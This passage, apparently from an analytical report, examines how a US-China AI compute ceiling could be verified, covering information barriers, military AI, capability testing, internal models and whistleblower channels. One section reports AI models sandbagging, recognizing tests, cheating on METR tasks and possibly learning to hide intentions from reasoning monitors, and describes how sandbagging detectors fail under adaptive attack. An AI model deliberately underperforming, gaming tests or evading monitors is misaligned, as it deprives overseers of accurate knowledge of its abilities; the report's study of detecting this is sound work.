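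Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. To check that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilize computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. As analysis improves, a rival can learn more from the same records, including records it stored years ago.

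He thinks this creates a loop. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, and those revive the fear of spying, so a technically better monitor can make agreement harder to reach. In the test-ban debate, one source of doubt was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be in practice.

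The argument is plausible, but it is about incentives, and Daley doesn't measure how much such records would reveal. Arms control history has at least one strong counterexample. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had verification that *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls extremely intrusive. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. But they mostly had to check the size and type of missiles leaving through a gate. They didn't need to know how the factory worked, whereas a data center's compliance depends on what happens inside its machines.

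Daley's loop would probably affect a ceiling more than it affects his own example, mutual warning, which he describes as a weaker bargain than a cap on capability because both sides may keep developing AI. A single missed project could defeat the purpose of a ceiling, so each government would have a stronger reason to demand intrusive checks. Panda and McKeon consider politics, more than technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification. They also warn against designing verification around the worst case, but that advice is harder to follow when the worst case is a rival's decisive advantage.

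### Answers that reveal less

Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Nuclear engineers have built small devices called information barriers on a similar principle. The radiation from a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but it can also reveal details of the design. An information barrier takes the full measurement inside a sealed box, compares it with criteria both sides have agreed on, and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on prototypes from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

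As with the monitoring devices in data centers, both sides have to trust the box, so they could design it jointly and build several copies. Suppose the host stores ten copies, and the inspectors choose five at random to take apart and one of the other five to use. If the host has doctored one copy so that it always shows green, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding it and a 10 percent chance of using it. If the host doctors more copies, the chance that the inspectors use a doctored one without finding another falls to 9 percent with two and 5 percent with three. These figures assume that the inspectors recognize a doctored box when they take it apart, which is much easier with a simple detector than with a modern processor.

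The isolated computers proposed for checking data center traffic would be an AI version of this box. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions freely. An inspector could find the exact number of chips at a site, out of a million possibilities, in 20 questions by asking whether it has more than 500,000, then more than 250,000 or 750,000, and so on. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this doesn't show the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

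He also recommends joint testing before governments commit to positions. The precedent is an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing the seismic methods later adopted in a test-ban treaty. Joint testing for AI verification would have to move much faster, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises by laboratories, chip makers and scientists. None of these methods can check a machine that the host keeps away from the sealed box, so inspectors would still have to search the building.

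### What outsiders can see of military AI

Military programs have the strongest reasons for secrecy and the strongest motive to cheat. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control doesn't fit AI at all, because counting and capping weapons doesn't suit a general-purpose technology. Chemical inspections partly answer this objection. Trapp writes that chemistry doesn't lend itself to strict accounting either, so inspectors mostly depend on risk assessment and spot checks. CNAS (2022) judges a general ban on military AI likely infeasible but sees potential for limits on particular uses. How well a verifier could check those limits differs greatly between large computing sites, command systems and weapons.

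Large military computing sites are the easiest to find, because they need the same chips, power and cooling as civilian ones, but learning what they compute is hard. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AI-capable processors and runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. Each processor is roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so the machine could complete the example's forbidden run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months. Its location is public, but Chinese inspectors couldn't examine its software without risking the exposure of American warhead secrets.

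An information barrier might help there. Physics simulations rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a sealed monitor could report only which kind of work dominated. A host could disguise training by running it in 64-bit arithmetic, but that would be about eight times slower on these processors.

AI for planning and command is harder to detect because it can run on a modest number of ordinary servers. Outsiders can look at contracts, job advertisements and exercises, and above all at how many people a headquarters needs for the number of decisions it makes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, Georgetown University, 2024) describes an American army unit that used AI-supported software to do targeting with about 20 people, compared with about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A change of that size would be difficult to hide from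 a rival's intelligence service for long.

Tempo also limits how long people can have spent reviewing each target. If 20 officers work 12-hour shifts and approve 1,000 targets a day, each target gets at most 14 minutes of one officer's time. At 10,000 targets a day, each gets less than a minute and a half. Such figures can rule out careful human review but can't confirm it, because an officer with 14 minutes may still approve whatever the software recommends after a few seconds. Militaries also speed up for ordinary reasons, such as better communications or a larger war.

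Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are the hardest to verify. A drone that a pilot controls by radio may look exactly like one that picks its own targets. The owner can turn one into the other by loading new software, so inspecting the code in peacetime would show only what the weapon was running that day. Outsiders may notice orders for more powerful onboard processors, exercises with many drones and few operators, or drones that keep attacking after jamming has cut their radio links. These signs are all ambiguous. For example, the processors may be for navigation, and a jammed drone may be receiving commands through a fiber-optic cable.

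The software in an autonomous weapon probably falls far below any ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence. A ceiling therefore wouldn't ban autonomous weapons, and failing to verify a ban on them wouldn't by itself undermine the ceiling. States that wanted both the ceiling and the ban would need separate checks for each.

### Proving that a person was in control

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, set out the best-known proposal for such checks. They would have each state keep evidence that a person controlled every attack, since nobody can reliably prove from outside that a weapon lacks the software to attack on its own. It would work roughly as follows:

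1. For each attack, the weapon system records what the operator saw, the command the operator gave and who was responsible.
2. The state deposits a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the record with an international body. The record itself stays secret.
3. If someone later questions an attack, the state produces the record. Inspectors check that it matches the hash, so the state can't have written or altered it after the hash was deposited.

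The method protects secrets well, because the state discloses only the few records that inspectors ask about. A state could easily remove a human operator, but to cheat it would also have to forge a convincing record at the time of each attack.

The most serious difficulty, as with chips, is ensuring that the records are complete. A state could deposit hashes for its supervised attacks and none for the others. Victims could help, since they know when and where they were hit, and an attack with no matching hash would be suspicious. But the attacker could deny responsibility, or claim that jamming or an explosion had destroyed the record. Many attacks in a large war would also leave no witness who could tell what kind of weapon was used.

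Even a genuine record may prove only that a person pressed a button. If the software found the target, recommended the attack and gave the person three seconds to object, governments will disagree about whether that was human control. Some ship and air defense systems already have automatic modes because incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to decide on each one. A treaty would have to exempt those systems or define how much control is enough.

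Another problem is that few governments would hand over combat records during a war, so most checks would come after the advantage from cheating had already been gained. The records are therefore weak protection against a sudden switch to autonomous operation, but they would still be useful for investigating particular attacks and for showing in peacetime exercises that a military trains its operators to stay in control.

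Limits on the number, size or range of certain drones would be simpler to verify, because inspectors can count and measure these. Such limits would reduce the damage that hidden autonomy could do, but would not show whether a drone had it. They would also restrict drones under human control, which many militaries now consider essential.

### What governments have promised

Existing commitments on military AI contain none of these checks. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding in November 2026 that covers more military decisions, but their written statement didn't include it. An American-led declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI has more than 50 supporters but isn't legally binding. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending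 endorsed principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result. In late 2025, more than 150 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution encouraging progress toward rules, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

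### What a military exemption would do

With so little agreed, negotiators might be tempted to exempt the military from a ceiling altogether, and they would have many precedents. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The American version of the Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. Even the standard nuclear safeguards agreement allows a state to withdraw material from inspection for non-weapon military uses, such as submarine fuel.

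A full exemption for military programs would limit the ceiling to civilian AI. A government could move its best researchers and chips to a military base and legally exceed the ceiling there. The other parties would have to assume that it might be doing so, which would give them a reason to do the same. The exemption would also make civilian AI harder to verify, since a government could explain missing chips, an unregistered data center or a sudden demand for electricity by saying it was for military use.

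Exempting a fixed amount of computing would do less harm. If the parties wanted at least ten years of warning before exempt machines could complete the example's forbidden run, each state could keep about 4,000 H100-equivalents outside detailed monitoring. El Capitan alone has about 11 times that. Existing military supercomputers would therefore need some form of managed access, and inspectors would have to count the exempt chips regularly to check that no more had been added.

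Even 4,000 chips would be more than enough to *run* a forbidden model. The parties could apply the ceiling to military models and still let the military keep its data, plans and weapons designs secret. But inspectors would then need a way to test classified models without learning what they were for.

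## Testing for capabilities that are withheld

A ceiling limits what a model can do, so the verifier has to test models. The tests may understate a model's ability. This can happen in three ways, which need different checks.

| What happens | Does the owner know? | Checks most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps a stronger model out of sight | Yes | Accounting for chip use, matching the tested model to the one in use, looking for unexplained gains |
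| The owner submits a model altered to look weaker | Yes | Training the model further before the test, re-running parts of its declared training |
| The model underperforms of its own accord | Perhaps not | Reading its reasoning, comparing its work in tests and in ordinary use, training it further |

Better tests can help against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the owner arranged it or the model does it unprompted. They don't help against a hidden model, because nobody submits it for testing. If a model sandbags unprompted, its owner is being deceived too and may well help the verifier, but an owner who arranged the sandbagging will supply false records and explanations.

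### Finding the most a model can do

Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. A model often does much worse on a bare question than it does with help, so they add help of several kinds:

1. **Prompting.** The evaluator tries clearer instructions and worked examples, and keeps whatever gives the best score.
2. **Tools.** Extra software lets the model run code, search, keep notes and correct its own mistakes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that the capability of such a system lies in this software as much as in the model.
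3. **More computing per task.** The model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. If it solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, and a program can recognize a correct solution, 100 independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of producing one.
4. **Further training.** The evaluator adjusts the model's weights using examples of the task done well. This requires access to the weights, or an owner who does the training under supervision.

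A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, however much help the evaluator gives. A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, may need help that nobody has thought of, or may be deliberately underperforming, and testing it on more tasks doesn't show which. If a model fails 300 similar tasks in a row, its success rate on such tasks is probably below 1 percent, but this estimate applies only to the help it had and assumes that it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

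Enforcing a ceiling requires an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and Scher states that nobody can currently establish one. The verifier could therefore certify only models that score well below the ceiling. The size of that margin would be a matter of judgment, and owners would press for a small one because a large one would forbid useful models.

### How a certified model can exceed the ceiling

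The owner can use the same four kinds of help after the test. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a system that uses repeated attempts or longer reasoning. If this is ever true, a model trained just within the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could match one trained with a hundred times as much computing.

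A certificate should therefore cover the model's weights, its tools and the maximum amount of computing it may use on one task. The owner would need a new test before changing any of them. Inspectors in a monitored data center could check the weights and how much computing the model uses. Tools are harder to control because they can run on ordinary computers elsewhere.

Tools also improve while a model's weights stay the same. A model that passed in the first year of an agreement might exceed the ceiling in the tenth with software that didn't exist when it was tested. The verifier would have to retest old models regularly with the best tools available and withdraw certificates from some that people had used lawfully for years.

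Existing methods of supervising models in use would not hold a determined government to these conditions. Ansari rated twenty such methods and found that fifteen had commercial technology in production, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Three readings of one model

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gave an example of how uncertain a capability measurement can be. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids.

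The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts. The last column compares each result with an invented ceiling of 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range | Against a 50-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Undecided |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | Above |

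METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for comparing products. A verifier could not safely do the same, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut may still be able to do the task properly. Excluding these attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of the resulting range is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

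METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Those were reasonable grounds for judging a cooperative company, but someone verifying a ceiling could not rely on scores supplied by an owner they suspect of exceeding it.

Besides the cheating, the tests included few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the tests provide little information about models above that level. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same problem with an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest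 tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A fixed ceiling would make this testing easier in one respect, since evaluators could spend years writing tasks close to the limit without having to keep up with a moving frontier. But they would also need many tasks above the limit to distinguish a model just below it from one far above it. Each of those tasks might take people months to complete, which makes them expensive to write and check.

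Even full cooperation doesn't guarantee agreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had seen extensive private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Such a disagreement would matter more between rival governments, which would also have less evidence.

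### Experiments on detecting sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic public trial of sandbagging detection, a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organizers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" of three or four people then tried to work out which models were sandbagging.

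In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

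Training was nonetheless the most useful method, while prompting was unreliable. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That difficulty matters much less for a ceiling than it did in the game, because the verifier mainly needs to know what a model can do and doesn't have to determine whether it was hiding anything. If a little training lifts a model above the ceiling, the verifier should refuse to certify it even if the model was honest, because the owner could do the same training the next day.

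Training has other limits that matter more. Demonstrations worked only when they came from the same kind of task that the model was failing on purpose, so the verifier would have to know which abilities to look for. The demonstrations also have to be correct. The blue team got its examples from a stronger model, but a ceiling would outlaw any model stronger than the limit. Human experts could write some, though perhaps not for tasks beyond any human. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag of their own accord. They add that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to give reliable detection rates.

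*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a sandbagging detector's score fell from 0.978 to 0.560 once the people training a small model had adapted to it. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The same experiments tested probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. One probe appeared perfect, but it also flagged 99 percent of examples from models that had received harmless extra training, because it had learned to recognize retraining in general. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise notes that probes vary from model to model and generalize poorly across kinds of deception. A probe could help a verifier choose which models to examine more closely, but its results would be weak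 grounds for accusing a state.

Psychologists use a simpler test to check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers should get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On 200 questions, a guesser has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting 30 or fewer right, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small models told to underperform. The models tended to choose answers by their position in the list instead of avoiding the correct ones, so this test would miss them. More capable models might behave differently, but they could also hide their knowledge by aiming for a plausible score.

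*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that auditors could use its method to bring out withheld abilities, but that a bad actor could use it to train models whose abilities are harder to bring out. Because published methods can be misused in this way, a verifier would probably keep some of its tests secret, although inspected states would then find it harder to check that the tests were fair.

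### Models that recognize a test

A model that sandbags only when it matters has to recognize when it is being tested. METR observed substantial test awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often it occurred. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation and could imitate weaker systems. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model is holding back, because knowing about a test can also lead to more effort, as it usually does for students.

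Evaluators can measure a model's willingness to underperform by giving it a reason to do so. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test with two versions of the same data-analysis questions, one plain and one that opens with a note that models scoring too high will lose some of their abilities. A model that does well on the plain version and badly on the other has the ability and is hiding it. The researchers had instructed their models to protect themselves this way, so the test can show whether a method detects the behavior, but not how common it is.

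A verifier could adapt the design by slipping test questions into a model's ordinary work. If the model does markedly better on these questions than in an announced test, it probably detected the announced test and held back. Whoever runs the model must cooperate, so this method suits cases where the owner also worries about being deceived.

Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they answer. For GPT-5, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of those notes, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also completed a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. A hostile owner could lie on the checklist and train a model to write notes that look harmless. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning,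 because such training can teach a model to conceal its intentions.

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior was so easy to see, since worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. A later model that seemed much better behaved might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that an ordinary test before release can't determine whether it has, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

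### Models that companies keep to themselves

AI companies routinely use unreleased models internally, so a model can be secret without a conspiracy. The company may still be testing the model, or may hold it back because it is expensive to run or gives the company an advantage.

Anthropic is the best-documented case. METR spent 11 weeks examining its research in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes the findings. Anthropic had three unreleased models (Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report), which it had finished training between July and October. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures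 come from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity, but they suggest that the gap between the two models mattered in daily work.

None of this broke any rule. Anthropic invited METR in, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company shared test scores for unreleased models. But a verifier that tested only released products would have missed those models. A ceiling agreement would therefore have to require owners to declare a model when they start training it and to let inspectors test saved versions during training.

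Owners will resist publishing what such tests reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Under a ceiling agreement, the other developers might belong to a rival state. That state would have to either accept the verifier's conclusion without seeing the evidence or send inspectors it trusted to examine it.

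### Is the tested model the one in use?

An owner could submit a weak model for testing and run a stronger one. To rule this out, the verifier could combine several of the tools that monitor declared chips:

1. Before the test, the evaluator computes a hash of the weights.
2. Monitored chips include the hash of whatever model they are running in their signed workload records.
3. The verifier picks some logged answers at random, gives the same inputs to the tested model on a trusted cluster, and checks that the answers match.

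If one answer in 1,000 comes from a different model, a verifier who checks 3,000 answers at random has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, assuming the log of answers is complete and the check detects every mismatch. A chip owner that used a forbidden model only for its own research might log none of that work, so the verifier would also need to account for the chips' total computing capacity.

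Any change to the weights changes the hash, so companies that update their models every few weeks would need a new certificate each time. The verifier would need quick tests for small updates to avoid delaying them. The hash also identifies only the weights, so the verifier can't use it to learn what tools the owner has connected to the model.

Scher considers a stricter version, in which chips run only models on an approved list, so the verifier doesn't have to recognize every forbidden model. But much of the software that runs AI chips is proprietary, which makes it hard to prove which model a chip is running. The closest precedent Scher gives is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. The approach also does nothing about unmonitored chips.

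### Gains that nobody can explain

A hidden model may still have effects that outsiders can observe. If an agreement freezes the computing and research that improve models, their abilities should stop rising. Scher proposes that independent evaluators keep testing models and treat any unexplained improvement as a sign that someone has broken one of those restrictions.

The verifier would first have to rule out innocent explanations, the most likely being better tools. It could keep a copy of each certified model and retest it with the new tools. If the old model then does as well as the new one, the tools explain the gain. If the new model is still clearly better, its owner has to account for the difference, perhaps by showing the training that produced it. Scher cautions that researchers can't yet predict well how computing, data and methods translate into ability, so a surprising score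 can justify an investigation but not a verdict. The evaluators also need access to the improved model, which a fully secret project would never give them.

Without that access, the verifier can only look at what an organization produces. If a hundred people had a tool that made each of them 12 times as productive, they would do the work of 1,200. Outsiders might notice an unusual amount of software, an unusual number of patents or a run of discoveries in unrelated fields. A covert project could avoid this by keeping its results secret or releasing them slowly, but it would then lose much of the model's benefit.

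Anthropic's case suggests that such signs can be hard to see from outside. METR estimated that the company's models, including internal ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi puts the previous estimate at about 1.7 and acknowledges that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that there was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Anthropic was not trying to hide the acceleration and had published estimates of it, so outsiders would have less evidence about a project that was trying to hide its progress.

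## Learning from insiders and intelligence

Someone who works on a covert project can tell the verifier what its computers are for, who ordered the work and where the other sites are. Satellites and power meters can't show any of this. Insiders also know about research that leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

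Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. These lists leave out most of the builders, technicians, suppliers and accountants who might notice an undeclared data center. A state that wanted to defeat the monitoring hardware would also need specialists, who are scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so the verifier could plausibly meet most of the leading ones.

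Actors who hide a project usually guard against informants by dividing the work so that few people understand it. Most of the workers who enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs didn't know what they were making. But a technician who knows nothing about a project's purpose can still contradict a declaration by reporting, for instance, that he installed 900 servers in a hall where the owner declared 600.

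### Why people speak or stay silent

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what leads people to report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They researched each case in news reports, interviews and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders.

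At least 26 of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, while ten had a grudge and eight had some hope of money. Common deterrents were social pressure (at least 14 cases), fear of retaliation (13) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (12). The true numbers for these deterrents may be much higher, because the sources often didn't reveal what had held a person back. The fear of retaliation was justified, since 17 to 20 of the whistleblowers suffered it and at least four received death threats.

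Half of them first reported the problem inside their own organization. In a covert project, an internal report would warn the people hiding it, so the verifier has to make sure potential informants know about an outside channel beforehand.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, includes only successful reports and favors famous cases. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers wanted to stay anonymous, which probably understates how common that wish is. The sample also provides little evidence of how much money influences whistleblowers, because only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. For a verifier, the most serious gap is that the data doesn't show how many other people knew about the wrongdoing and said nothing.

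### Safe channels and asylum

An employee can't safely report a violation through an encrypted website if his government can watch his screen. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier secure a building near the developer's offices, and that the agreement require the developer to send relevant employees there regularly. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a long visit doesn't reveal who reported something. Inside, employees can use a computer to read their employer's declarations about their work and say whether the declarations are true. Both sides guard the computer, but neither side's representative can see the screen. The parties agree in advance that an employee may describe a violation and where to look for evidence, but may not hand over code or model weights.

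The developer could leave its accomplices off the list of staff or send impostors. The verifier can compare the list with publications and social media, and anyone who took part in the deception could reveal it during a visit. But the arrangement works only for declared organizations. A state won't send the staff of a project it denies having, so those staff would need an anonymous channel or a way out of the country to report it.

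Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have the parties offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and help with the journey. It would also void nondisclosure agreements that stop people from reporting violations and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty. Nuclear safeguards agreements contain no such protection. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave a British newspaper his photographs of it. Israeli agents abducted him in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison.

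The United States has laws that could serve as models for giving informants asylum. One from 1949 allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle with their immediate families, and another from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Neither would help an informant whose government has taken away his passport or keeps his children at home while he travels. The draft therefore also covers relatives and close associates, but other countries can do little for them until they leave.

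### Paying for information

The best-known reward program belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Congress created the program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. People qualify if they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, and they receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the program paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and September 2024. Its *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* puts awards in the next two fiscal years at about $60 million and $158 million, which brings the total to about $2.4 billion.

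Most whistleblower tips lead nowhere. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports about 26,000 tips and 65 award winners in fiscal 2026, or one winner for every 400 tips, though most winners sent their tips in earlier years. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two people sent about 14,000 tips in 2024, more than everyone else combined. Beri and Baker cite a staff of 30 to 50 for sorting tips. At the 2026 volume, 40 people would each sort about 650 tips a year. Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026) quotes lawyers who say AI is causing a surge of tips. A body verifying the AI ceiling should expect the same, and a cheating state could send it thousands of false tips.

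The percentage rule would work for companies but not for governments, because a state running a covert project is unlikely to pay a fine. For governments, the parties would instead have to pay rewards from a common fund. Beri and Baker warn that a reward must be smaller than the sanction, or the whistleblower and the wrongdoer could stage a violation and split the profit. A common fund would be open to the same fraud. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, someone could buy 17 H100s for about $530,000, have a friend report the violation and share a $5 million reward. The fund should therefore pay little for small violations.

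Scher and colleagues leave cash rewards out of their draft because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Scher suggests that leaders could instead make reporting respectable by publicly ordering it, as CIA Director James Schlesinger did in 1973 when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An honest government would lose little by giving such an order, and a dishonest one that gave it might later find it harder to recruit people for a secret project.

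### Interviews

Interviewers can learn from people who never decided to inform on anyone. If five engineers worked on the same training run, an interviewer can ask each of them separately when it crashed, how long the repairs took and which machines they moved. If the engineers have agreed on a false story, their answers may conflict, because people usually don't settle every detail in advance.

Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees for the interviewee's safety. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This oversight protects secrets, but few people will accuse their government while one of its officials is listening. Baker and colleagues would instead fix the permitted questions in advance. Employees could tell their employer afterward if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets,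 so no official would need to be in the room.

The right to a private interview may not be enough. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to question people without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists insisted on having a witness or a tape recorder, and no interviews took place abroad before the American invasion of 2003. The invasion rested on the mistaken belief that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction.

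Regular interviews with the most important researchers would be affordable. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. If each team of two held two interviews a day for 200 days a year, 13 teams could interview them all annually. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 175 teams. The draft also proposes monitoring where former AI researchers work, so that interviewers can ask about anyone who suddenly disappears.

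### Can the verifier tell who is lying?

People are poor at detecting lies without equipment. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, does better. The US National Research Council's 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, found that in tests about a specific event it distinguished lies from the truth well above chance but far from perfectly. The council expected lower accuracy in screening, where the examiner doesn't know whether anything has happened. It gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A fairly accurate test, set to catch eight of the spies, would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If the test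 were set to flag only about 40 innocent people, eight of the spies would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar examined the research published since the review and concluded that its findings still held. Newer methods use AI to analyze faces. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. If it were 98 percent accurate for both spies and innocent people, it would flag nearly all ten spies among the council's 10,000 employees, along with about 200 innocent people. That would be much better than the polygraph, but laboratory volunteers have little to lose and no training in beating the test.

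Researchers disagree about whether to develop the technology further. Scher lists it as an option and notes that even a weak signal can show whom to investigate. Baker and colleagues advise against it because governments could abuse it. On the evidence so far, a verifier could at most treat a failed test as a reason for a second interview.

### Money, messages and spies

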